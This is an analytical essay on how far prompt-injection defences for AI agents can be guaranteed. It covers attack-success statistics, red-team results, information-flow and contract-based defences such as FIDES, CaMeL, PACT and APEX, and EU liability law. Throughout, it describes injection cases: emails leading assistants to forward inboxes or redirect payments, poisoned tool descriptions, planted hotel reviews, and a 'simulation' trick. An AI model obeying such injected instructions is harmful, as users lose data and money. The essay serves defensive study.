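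The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but "solved" goes too far. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Real attackers choose their pages deliberately, so the rate they achieve could be higher.

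### What an attack success rate assumes

An attack success rate is the share of a particular set of attacks that worked. As an assume-guarantee contract, it would read roughly like this:

- *Assumption*: the attacks that reach the model resemble the attacks in the test.
- *Guarantee*: at most a share p of them succeed.

A guarantee that a model will resist instructions in third-party content depends on real attacks resembling those used to test it. Nobody can vouch for that assumption, because it concerns how strangers will behave. A developer can broaden the test and repeat it, but cannot limit attackers to the techniques it covers.

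The guarantee also differs from those in the earlier contracts because it describes a rate over many runs. If the mail assistant forwards a user's inbox to a thief, the user cannot show that the developer broke the guarantee, because a single run does not show that the rate is above 0.5%. An auditor who ran thousands of attacks could show that the developer's figure was wrong.

An attack success rate depends heavily on the population of attacks used to measure it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original rates may well have been accurate for the attacks used in those tests.

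Testing with more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. The worst of these attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

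The researchers think the tools were partly to blame, because they kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent it had already finished the user's task. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded there. Still, the result is a good reason to ask how many different techniques a vendor's "thousands of attacks" contain.

The same researchers trained agents to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on a public test succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

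Rankings can also shift between benchmarks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, only one of which was injection, so this is weak evidence about injection tests in particular. It suggests that a good score on one safety test is a poor guide to scores on the others.

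### A hundred attempts, or a thousand

A content author can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a thousand attempts, it is about 99.3%.

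| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On this calculation, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed against even the most resistant model in the competition. But this holds only if the attempts are independent, and the evidence is against that. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have produced at least one success 38% of the time, and a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

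One explanation is that attempts resemble each other. If an attacker sends a hundred rewordings of a trick that the model has learned to resist, the last is hardly more likely to work than the first. Another is that some settings are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose attempts succeed 1.5% of the time in a third of products and never in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but a thousand attempts on a random product would succeed at least once only about 33% of the time, because two thirds of products are safe from this attacker. An integrator who knows only the average cannot tell whether its product is one of the vulnerable ones.

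The competition's steady growth in successes does not settle the question, because successes can arrive at a constant average rate even when they cluster around a few attackers, a few scenarios or one good trick. Dziemian and colleagues found such clusters. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

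Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An attacker with access to the same product can rehearse on a private account and send only the version that worked. In the competition, participants could watch how the agent responded before they submitted an attack for judging. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but about 13% of submissions did. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had worked on, at least half succeeded again. A single rehearsed email may therefore have a chance of success closer to one in two than one in two hundred.

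Attacks that beat one model can also work on others. Gray Swan took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. So if thousands of products use the same model, or similar ones, they are likely to fail at the same time. The integrator of a single mail assistant might see no failures for a year and then see them in the same week as everyone else.

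### What a low rate is still worth

A low rate still reduces losses. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 attempts like those in the competition reached an integrator's customers, a model with a rate of 8.5% would obey and conceal about 850 of them, and a model with a rate of 0.5% about 50. If every success caused the same loss, total losses would be 94% lower with the second model. Attackers would also need about 17 times as many attempts for each success, and some would give up.

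The number of attempts may be small, too. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day, but few of those inputs are attacks. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, an agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would meet about three injections in a year. That estimate leaves out disguised attacks, and agents don't browse at random. Email is riskier because a criminal can send as many messages to one inbox as its filters let through.

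How much a low attack success rate helps also depends on the harm. If each success costs the user one small fraudulent payment, halving the rate halves the expected loss. If the first success leaks the whole inbox, later ones add little, so the chance of at least one success matters more. Reducing that chance from 99% to 86% over a thousand independent attempts more than halves the expected number of successes, but the inbox is still very likely to leak.

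Integrators may also use the improvement to justify wider permissions. An assistant that follows injected instructions half as often but has access to twice as much valuable data is no safer. Lower rates therefore reduce expected harm only if integrators don't expand access enough to offset them, which the model developer can't control.

Developers do control their own testing, so they can make promises about it that someone could hold them to. A developer could commit to publishing the attack success rate in each setting for every release, along with the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. It could also commit to repeating the tests with attackers who know the defence. An integrator could use those figures to choose a model and decide what to connect it to. An expected five successes in a thousand hostile emails might be tolerable for an assistant that sorts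 newsletters, but would be hard to accept for one that can change the bank details on a payroll.

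## Guarantees enforced by the system around the model

A payroll assistant that follows instructions in five of every thousand hostile emails can do little harm if the software around it refuses to change anyone's bank details. Several research groups have built software of this kind to provide authorisation, one of the three promises in the last section. They assume the worst about a model that reads strangers' text, much as they would about an interface-confined adversary. Ordinary code decides which of the model's proposed actions to carry out, and it can do this without recognising hostile emails.

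### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Information-flow control* is a decades-old security technique in which software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapt it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a system called FIDES.

The system labels each item when a tool fetches it. An integrity label marks the item as trusted if only trusted people could have written it, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. The user's request counts as trusted. A stranger's email counts as untrusted, and only its sender and recipients may read it.

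The labels then spread to whatever the system makes from the data. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a text that draws on both. A text's integrity label is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Nobody can precisely trace which words in a model's input shaped its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read.

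Before each tool call, a policy engine made of ordinary code checks the labels against two rules:

- A call with consequences, such as a payment, runs only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data somewhere runs only if everyone at the receiving end may read that data.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an instruction to forward the latest message to an outsider. Once the model has read that email, the engine treats all its proposals as untrusted and refuses to write to the outsider. It also refuses to send the manager the summary the user asked for, because the model proposed that after reading the same email.

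FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. It stores the email and gives the model only a name for it, such as #read_emails_0. The planning model can pass that name to a second, *quarantined* model, which reads the email and writes the summary but has no tools. FIDES stores the summary under another name, and the planning model calls the mail tool with the manager's address and that name. Because the planning model has never read the email, its proposal is still trusted. The integrator's rule for the mail tool can therefore require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body. The quarantined model is as vulnerable to injected instructions as any other, and Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make it return an empty summary.

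Some tasks force the planner to learn something from the content. If the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if the inbox contains a meeting request, the planner has to know whether it does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and the integrator can decide that one bit of untrusted influence is acceptable. The planner then creates the event from the email's details without reading them, so a stranger could still put a bogus meeting in the calendar.

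Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark Xiao and colleagues used for ContrAgent, with GPT-4o and an attacker who knew the agent's tools. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. The benchmark's scorer counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers checked the successes it reported by hand and discarded those they thought it had misjudged. Across all the systems, the discarded cases included actions that the rules permitted and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. Zero is therefore a fair measure of how often attacks caused unauthorised actions, but a poor measure of how often they produced false summaries.

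With its rules on, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, while the unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99%. An ordinary agent under similar rules, but without the hidden variables, averaged 8 percentage points below FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead grew to 16 points, and its success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Better models seem to handle variables better, so newer ones may lose fewer tasks.

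The labels deserve more suspicion than the rules. AgentDojo does not supply any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a clean baseline, but it gives FIDES accurate information about where attacks arrive, which no integrator has. ContrAgent had a similar advantage. An integrator would have to work out the labels from facts about the product, such as whether the mail server has authenticated a sender's address.

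The formal guarantee about secrets, called *explicit secrecy*, only forbids directly copying confidential data to places outsiders can see. Someone who can watch which tools the assistant calls might still infer something about the data from the sequence. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter property because in practice it would stop the assistant from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything private.

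### CaMeL: the plan comes before the reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also separates planning from untrusted data. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and the plan then stays fixed. A quarantined model does the reading that the plan calls for. Policy code checks the arguments of each tool call, for instance to confirm that everyone invited to a meeting is trusted.

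If the user asks for a summary of Alice's latest email and a draft reply, the plan could be to fetch the email, summarise it and draft the reply. If a thief has taken over Alice's account and the email asks the assistant to forward the inbox, the assistant won't do so, because no step in the plan forwards anything. The thief can still influence what the draft contains.

Two groups with rival systems have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and got very different results. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, tested it with five models. It stopped every attack but completed only 11% to 31% of tasks, against 21% to 61% without a defence. *APEX* (2026) used a newer model and ran CaMeL's released code unchanged. CaMeL then completed 76% of tasks, against 89% for the undefended agent, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. The second result probably better reflects CaMeL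 as its developers built it.

CaMeL did worse on a benchmark that places the attacker's tools beside legitimate ones, where 13.8% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL has no ready-made policies for that benchmark, so *APEX* generated some from the tools' names and descriptions. The figure may reflect the quality of those policies more than CaMeL's design, but an integrator connecting an unfamiliar tool would also lack ready-made policies.

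### PACT: where each argument came from

The recipient and body of an email call for different levels of trust. If the user asks an assistant to summarise evil.com and email the summary to boss@company.com, the web page has to determine the body but must not determine the recipient. Fan and colleagues built PACT, published in May 2026, around this difference.

PACT gives each argument of each tool a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are *targets*, and message bodies and reports are *content*. Other roles cover commands, credentials, settings that change a tool's behaviour, and fields that select an object. Each role has a minimum level of trust, on a scale that runs from trusted constants through the user's instructions and ordinary tool outputs down to external material.

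PACT also records where every value came from. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest level of trust among them. In the example, PACT allows the call because the recipient came from the user, which is trusted enough for a target, and the body came from outside, which is trusted enough for content. If text on the page leads the model to write to attacker@evil.com instead, PACT blocks the call because the recipient's source is external. Saving the address in a file and reading it back later doesn't change this, because PACT keeps the record of its source. In controlled tests, security fell from 100% to 80% without this tracking across steps.

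In their work on FIDES, Costa and colleagues describe the same rule about recipients and bodies that PACT enforces, so Fan and colleagues are unfair to FIDES when they include it among earlier systems that can only allow or refuse a call as a whole. PACT adds a standard set of roles and an automatic way to assign them from a tool's name, argument names and description.

When the right sources were supplied by hand, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. In the full AgentDojo runs, where software had to infer roles and sources, it stopped every attack on the three strongest models. It completed 38% to 46% of tasks with those models, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL and 46% to 60% with no defence. The paper's text and results table give different security figures for two weaker models, 96.3% in one and 100% in the other. Either way, the security gain is small, because the undefended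 agents already passed 89% to 96% of the security tests. Each failed between one and three of the 27 injection tasks.

The inference step is the weak point because the proofs about PACT assume that it assigns roles and sources correctly. On 20 real MCP tools, the software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. PACT treats doubtful cases as less trusted, so some of the errors only block legitimate work, but wrongly marking an external value as more trusted creates a vulnerability. In a small but encouraging trial of 280 calls over seven days, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls.

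### APEX and the landlord's notice

Tracking sources through a model's own rewriting is difficult, and APEX is designed to avoid it. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into an *authorization contract*, a list of the effects the user has permitted and how the software must obtain each argument. Despite the name, this is not an assume-guarantee contract. It has four kinds of clause: *Acquire* clauses fetch something, *Derive* clauses pick a value out of what came back, *Conditional* clauses apply a fixed calculation or test, and *Effect* clauses permit an action.

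Suppose a tenant pays £1,000 a month to an account ending 4471 and tells an assistant, "Raise my rent payment by the increase in the landlord's notice." The contract for this request might read:

| Clause | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire | Read the notice |
| 2 | Acquire | Read the existing payment |
| 3 | Derive | The increase is the figure the notice gives for the rise in rent |
| 4 | Conditional | New amount = existing amount + increase |
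| 5 | Effect | Update the payment, with the amount from clause 4 and the account from clause 2 |

The notice announces a rise of £50. Somebody has added a line asking tenants to pay into an account ending 9902. The model treats the line as genuine and proposes a payment of £1,050 to that account.

The software finds the matching Effect clause and traces each argument back to its source. The amount traces through clause 4 to the notice and the existing payment, and £1,000 plus £50 makes £1,050. The account traces to clause 2, which gives 4471. The proposal has 9902, so the software refuses it. It can then rebuild the call from the checked values, as a payment of £1,050 to 4471. Although the notice was untrusted, it could supply one number because the tenant had asked for that number, but it could not supply the account.

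Now suppose the notice gives a false figure, announcing a rise of £500. The assistant proposes £1,500 to 4471, every argument traces back correctly, and the payment goes through. *APEX* excludes this kind of harm from its guarantee. The gap is in what the user authorised, and closing it requires a task-specific rule.

But the remaining harm is smaller than before. A forger cannot collect the money because it goes to the real landlord, so a tenant who overpays has a good chance of getting the excess back. A dishonest landlord would collect it, but the tenant can identify the landlord and has a lease that sets the rent. If a stranger forged the notice, nobody is responsible for the assumption that "the notice gives the true increase", unless the integrator accepts notices only from a verified address.

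A limit on the rise would also help. If the tenant had added "as long as it's no more than 10%", the contract could include that test, since APEX's fixed operations cover percentages and thresholds. The £500 rise would fail the test. A false rise of £90 would still pass, but it would cost the tenant £90 a month instead of £500.

The example is also vulnerable if the notice contains two figures that could be the increase, because clause 3 does not determine which is right and a model belonging to the defence chooses between them. The proof that APEX permits only authorised effects assumes that this model chooses correctly, that the contract matches the request, and that the system's records of what each tool returned are accurate.

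APEX uses decoys to catch information that doesn't belong in an otherwise permitted action. It replaces some untrusted values that the task doesn't need with random tokens. If one of these tokens appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used something the user never asked it to use, and the software blocks the call.

In its developers' tests, APEX let through no attacks on five benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth, which was a single case in 180. With no attack under way, it completed 87% of AgentDojo tasks, nearly as many as the undefended agent. It wrongly blocked a legitimate step in about 4% of all attack cases. It also let nothing through when attackers adapted to it, but they had at most ten rewrites per target. Earlier tests showed that a few hundred tries can badly damage defences that look perfect, so the adaptive result is weaker evidence than it appears.

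| System | Who tested it on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed by the undefended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | None, after a manual recount | 41–59% | 70–99% |
| CaMeL | Fan and colleagues | None | 11–31% | 21–61% |
| CaMeL | *APEX* | 1.1% | 76% | 89% |
| PACT | Fan and colleagues | None, by the paper's results table | 19–46% | 21–61% |
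| APEX | *APEX* | None | 87% | 89% |

The ranges for FIDES are across environments, and those for CaMeL and PACT in the tests by Fan and colleagues are across models. Only rows from the same testers are comparable, and each time the testers' own system did better.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The systems described so far check each action themselves, so their rules have to be simple enough for software to apply on the spot. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent may propose any call but has to attach a mathematical proof that the call satisfies the contract. A program called the *Airlock* writes the statement to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it takes a lot of work, so people have to trust only a small part of the system.

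In the paper's running example, a family's assistant hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, fees included.
- The passport goes to the designated consulate and nobody else.
- Every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same rating. It then books another hotel, with a rating of 8, for €900. If it also tried to book a room for €1,200, the total would be €2,100 and again no proof would exist.

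An email that appears to be from the visa office contains an instruction to send the passport to x@visa.io. The model follows the instruction, but the call fails because that address is not on the approved list. The Airlock does not need to detect that the email was an injection. Once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the visa office refuses, or thirty days pass, the family gets the fee back.

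Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold at all times, including while a call is running, for every possible agent and every sequence of requests. They also prove that the contract ends as the parties agreed. They formalised the work in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Their listed contributions include theorems, code and reusable modules, but no measurement of how many tasks agents finish under the system.

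The theorems' assumptions don't mention the agent. In contract terms, the assumption A covers the Airlock, its isolation and the tools, and the guarantee G is the list of conditions. A hostile email acts through the agent that reads it, so A can still hold whatever the email makes the agent do. By contrast, a single message made the invented developer's assumption false.

The assumptions still need someone behind them. Ciliberto and colleagues want each one recorded with whoever undertakes to answer for it, as part of signing. The natural candidates are fairly clear:

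- The tools do what their formal descriptions claim. The tool provider can answer for this, and the parties review the evidence before they sign.
- The Airlock runs the published software and gives the agent no other way out. Its developers can answer for the design, and both parties can check which copy is running through *remote attestation*, a way to verify a distant machine's software.
- The conditions express what the parties wanted. Only the parties can answer for this, and no theorem can repair an agreement that they wrote badly.
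- The ratings are sensible. A model with a fixed prompt produces them, and the parties agree in advance to accept its verdict as the truth.

The last assumption lets third-party content back in, because the rating model reads photos and reviews from strangers. A hotel could plant text in its own reviews that causes the model to rate it a 9, and the agent would then have a valid proof for booking it. Fixing the model and the prompt at signing prevents the agency from changing them later, but the hotel can still influence what the model reads.

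### Gaps between the controls

A real product would probably combine several of these controls, and it could fail between them. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9" and a later component looks up the merchant's bank account. If that component supplies the attacker's account, the final check still finds the component's valid digital signature on a permitted kind of payment. Meged found a similar gap between the stages of a coding agent.

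They propose an assume-guarantee contract for each control. The contract states the control's assumption and guarantee, which fields it must leave unchanged, and which changes it may make with evidence. Each control's guarantee must satisfy the next control's assumptions. In the payment example, a trusted directory must confirm the link between merchant 9 and the account number, so that a corrupt component cannot invent one.

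In 2,560 simulated attacks, the full system caused no harmful effects, while the strongest version with parts removed caused one in 65.6% of them. Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves and run a company, ZAST.AI. They describe the result as a conformance test that has no bearing on how often real attacks would succeed, and they do not claim that the directory's information is true.

### What each system still trusts

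| What has to be right | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT | APEX | Proof-Carrying Contracts | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Trusted, the only basis for the plan | Trusted | Trusted, the basis for the contract | The signed agreement replaces it | The user, or the parties who sign |
| Tool descriptions | Trusted | Policies depend on them | Argument roles depend on them | Registered interfaces trusted, descriptive wording not | Formal models must match the real tools | The tool provider, and the integrator who reviews them |
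| Labels | On all data | On the values that policies check | Source of every value | None, but records of tool results must be accurate | None, but the agreement must name the right recipients | The integrator, and the mail provider for verified senders |
| The checker | Policy engine | Policy code | Monitor | Matching scripts | Proof checker and Airlock | The integrator, or both parties for the Airlock |
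| A model | The planner | The planner | A classifier for doubtful sources | A defender that drafts the contract and settles close calls | Only the rating model, if the parties appoint one | The developer for its test results, the integrator or the parties for choosing it |

Every row has a name in the last column, which is an improvement on "no email tries to steer the assistant". But the names do not all provide the same level of assurance. An integrator can thoroughly test a few hundred lines of checking code and take responsibility for it in the ordinary way. Nobody can vouch for a model in that way, so for the last row a developer can offer a measured error rate instead, though the model has an easier job than before. APEX's drafting model, for instance, reads the user's request before any third-party text arrives, so an attacker has not provoked its mistakes. In the attack cases, it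 got the contract wrong 34 times in 5,486.

The row on tool descriptions matters because a malicious server can hide instructions there. FIDES explicitly treats descriptions as trusted, so an integrator who relies on it has to vet every server first. APEX assumes that descriptions may be hostile. On a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, 36% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none succeeded against APEX.

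### Harmful text in a permitted place

Once an argument has passed the checks on its source, none of these systems restricts what it contains, so an attacker can put harmful content in it. PACT calls this a *content-channel attack* and excludes it from its guarantee. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of a web page, the page's author can slip a phishing link into the summary. The recipient and the source of the body both match the user's request, so the message passes the checks and the colleague gets the link from someone they trust.

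An integrator can add rules for particular kinds of content, such as removing links from outside text, as Microsoft did by blocking certain untrusted links in Copilot. It can also cap amounts, as with the tenant's 10% limit. Ordinary prose is harder to restrict because a false sentence has the same form as a true one, and checking whether it is true would again require a guarantee about judgement, which none of these systems provides.

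### When the plan depends on the reading

The other limit is that some tasks cannot be planned in advance, because the right sequence of steps depends on what the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks this way, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design.

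Xiang and colleagues think the inability to revise a plan matters more than benchmark scores suggest. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a new plan or policy along the way, so a fixed plan does little harm to a system's score there. In real work, an ordinary error can break a fixed plan even when there is no attacker. A programming agent that finds a dependency missing has to change its plan, and nobody can know before it starts debugging which files it will need to open or run.

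They conclude that agents need to revise both their plans and their permissions as they go, and that someone or something then has to tell harmless revisions from malicious ones. They would give part of that job to a model, but only one that reads a short structured description of the proposed change and never the raw web page or email. Their position paper does not test how well such a judge would hold up against an attacker who knows about it. *APEX* reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of its own contract, which cannot express "execute the TODOs in this email". It suggests explicit limits on who may give instructions and what those instructions may authorise, with the user approving any change to the limits.

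Even a perfect judge would fail in some cases. Suppose an agent is fixing a broken program, and a web page recommends installing a package that looks relevant. The package may be what the user needs, or it may be malware with a plausible name. Xiang and colleagues observe that people often follow such advice without checking it, and they would leave the decision to the user or to an organisation's policy. That makes someone responsible for the decision, though the user may know no more about the package than the agent does.

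## How law and official standards assign responsibility

A hostile email can cause harm even when an integrator has installed every available control, and many integrators will install few of them. The email's author may well have committed a crime, but the victim will rarely be able to identify them. A statute, unlike an agreement, binds people who never consented to it, so legislators can make an identifiable company pay for harm that a stranger triggered.

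### Software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a person who suffers certain kinds of harm from a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The rules now cover software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. They apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December 2026", left products launched on that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones from 1985, until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the new rules start a day earlier.

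The mail assistant's integrator is a manufacturer because it develops the product. A company is also a manufacturer if it has someone else build the assistant and sells it under its own name, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Supplying the assistant for free doesn't change this if the company does so in the course of business. Volunteers who publish an open-source mail connector are exempt, but a company that builds their connector into a commercial assistant can be liable for the connector's defects.

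The Directive does not count information, such as the contents of files, as a product, so the hostile email is not a product and its author is not a manufacturer. The user's claim does not depend on finding the author.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and progress on these has been uneven. In October 2026, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. An assistant already on sale stays under the 1985 rules until an update changes it substantially, and then it counts as a new product. Letting a summariser send mail might be such a change if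 the original risk assessment did not foresee it.

The UK is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products, with a final report due in late 2027.

### Why a stranger's attack is no excuse

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a company's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55, in the Directive's explanatory introduction, gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product".

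This is nearly the reverse of a contract that assumes no email tries to steer the assistant. A hostile email excuses any failure under that contract, but it is no excuse under the Directive if the assistant was defective.

The parties would therefore argue in court about whether the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and which safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements apply to it. A vulnerability can make a product defective, but a successful attack does not automatically prove that the product was defective.

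Suppose a hostile email makes the assistant delete a user's family photos, and the model obeys about one in two hundred such emails. The manufacturer can argue that no model resists every attack and that, under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the user cannot win just by naming a model with a lower attack success rate. The user can reply that warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, and that recital 32 keeps manufacturers liable for products designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour".

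The user's best argument is probably that the software around the model could have kept deleted files for a month or asked for confirmation. Costa and colleagues have shown that ordinary code can enforce stricter rules than these, so a court could reasonably expect a commercial product to include such safeguards. It would be harder to call an assistant defective for producing a false summary, since nobody yet knows how to prevent such errors reliably.

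A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is unlikely to work for indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated publicly in 2023. It does not cover known defects, even those that nobody can completely fix.

Manufacturers can also normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after launch, unless it comes from software they still control or from missing security updates. The company that hosts an assistant can update it at any time, so if attackers invent a new attack a year after launch, the manufacturer has to deal with it.

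### Which losses count

The Directive's main weakness for victims of prompt injection is the limited range of damage it covers. Article 6 lists death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. According to Recital 24, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves.

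| What a hostile email makes the assistant do | Does the Directive cover the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete private photos that have no backup | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| Delete private photos that the user can restore for free | Probably nothing to compensate | No material loss |
| Delete an inbox that the user has for both home and work | No | Partly professional data |
| Turn off the heating in a frost, so that a pipe bursts and floods the house | Yes | Damage to property |
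| Forward the inbox to a thief | No | A leak destroys no data |
| Pay a false invoice | No | Pure economic loss |
| Leak messages, after which the user becomes clinically depressed | Arguable | Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but a privacy breach alone does not |

The yes and no answers all assume that the assistant was defective. The list does not include the two attacks that criminals would find most profitable, stealing an inbox and redirecting a payment. The Directive also compensates only natural persons (human beings), so a small business that loses its customer records has no claim under it. ActuIA discusses the exclusion of lost money alongside JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves.

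The victim of a leak may do better under the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Directive leaves untouched. The regulation entitles people to compensation when a company breaks it, including by failing to protect personal data with appropriate security. In a December 2023 ruling on a cyberattack against Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The organisation also cannot escape liability merely because a third party carried out the attack. An integrator that decides how the assistant processes email would be in much the same position.

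Someone who lost money usually has to rely on contract, payment rules or a national law that requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gap this left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided about reviving the rules. Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree that, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, has been in force since 30 September 2026 and gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer.

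### The model as a component

The user in the photo example could also sue the model developer. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective, and a component can be intangible. The user can then claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

However, Article 11 gives component makers a defence that suits a model developer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. It could argue that the integrator connected a model with a published attack success rate to a tool that deletes files permanently. The integrator might answer that the developer had advertised the model for exactly this use. The defence is much weaker if the developer also wrote the software around the model and chose the default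 permissions, as the vendors of coding agents did.

An integrator is responsible for a connector's defects if it authorises the connection or presents the connector as part of its product. It is not responsible merely because it makes the connection technically possible or recommends certain brands. An integrator that allows any connector may therefore face less liability than one that builds in a few it has vetted, which is a poor incentive. But a court also has to consider how other products can be expected to affect the assistant, so an integrator that leaves the choice of connectors open would still have to make the assistant reasonably safe to use with them.

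### Disclaimers, careless users and proof

Article 15 prevents a company from using contract terms to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. A term that makes users responsible for whatever their assistant does would therefore not block a claim for deleted photos. It might still block a claim for lost money, depending on national law. Companies can also divide the cost among themselves by contract. For example, a small software supplier can have the integrator agree not to seek reimbursement from it.

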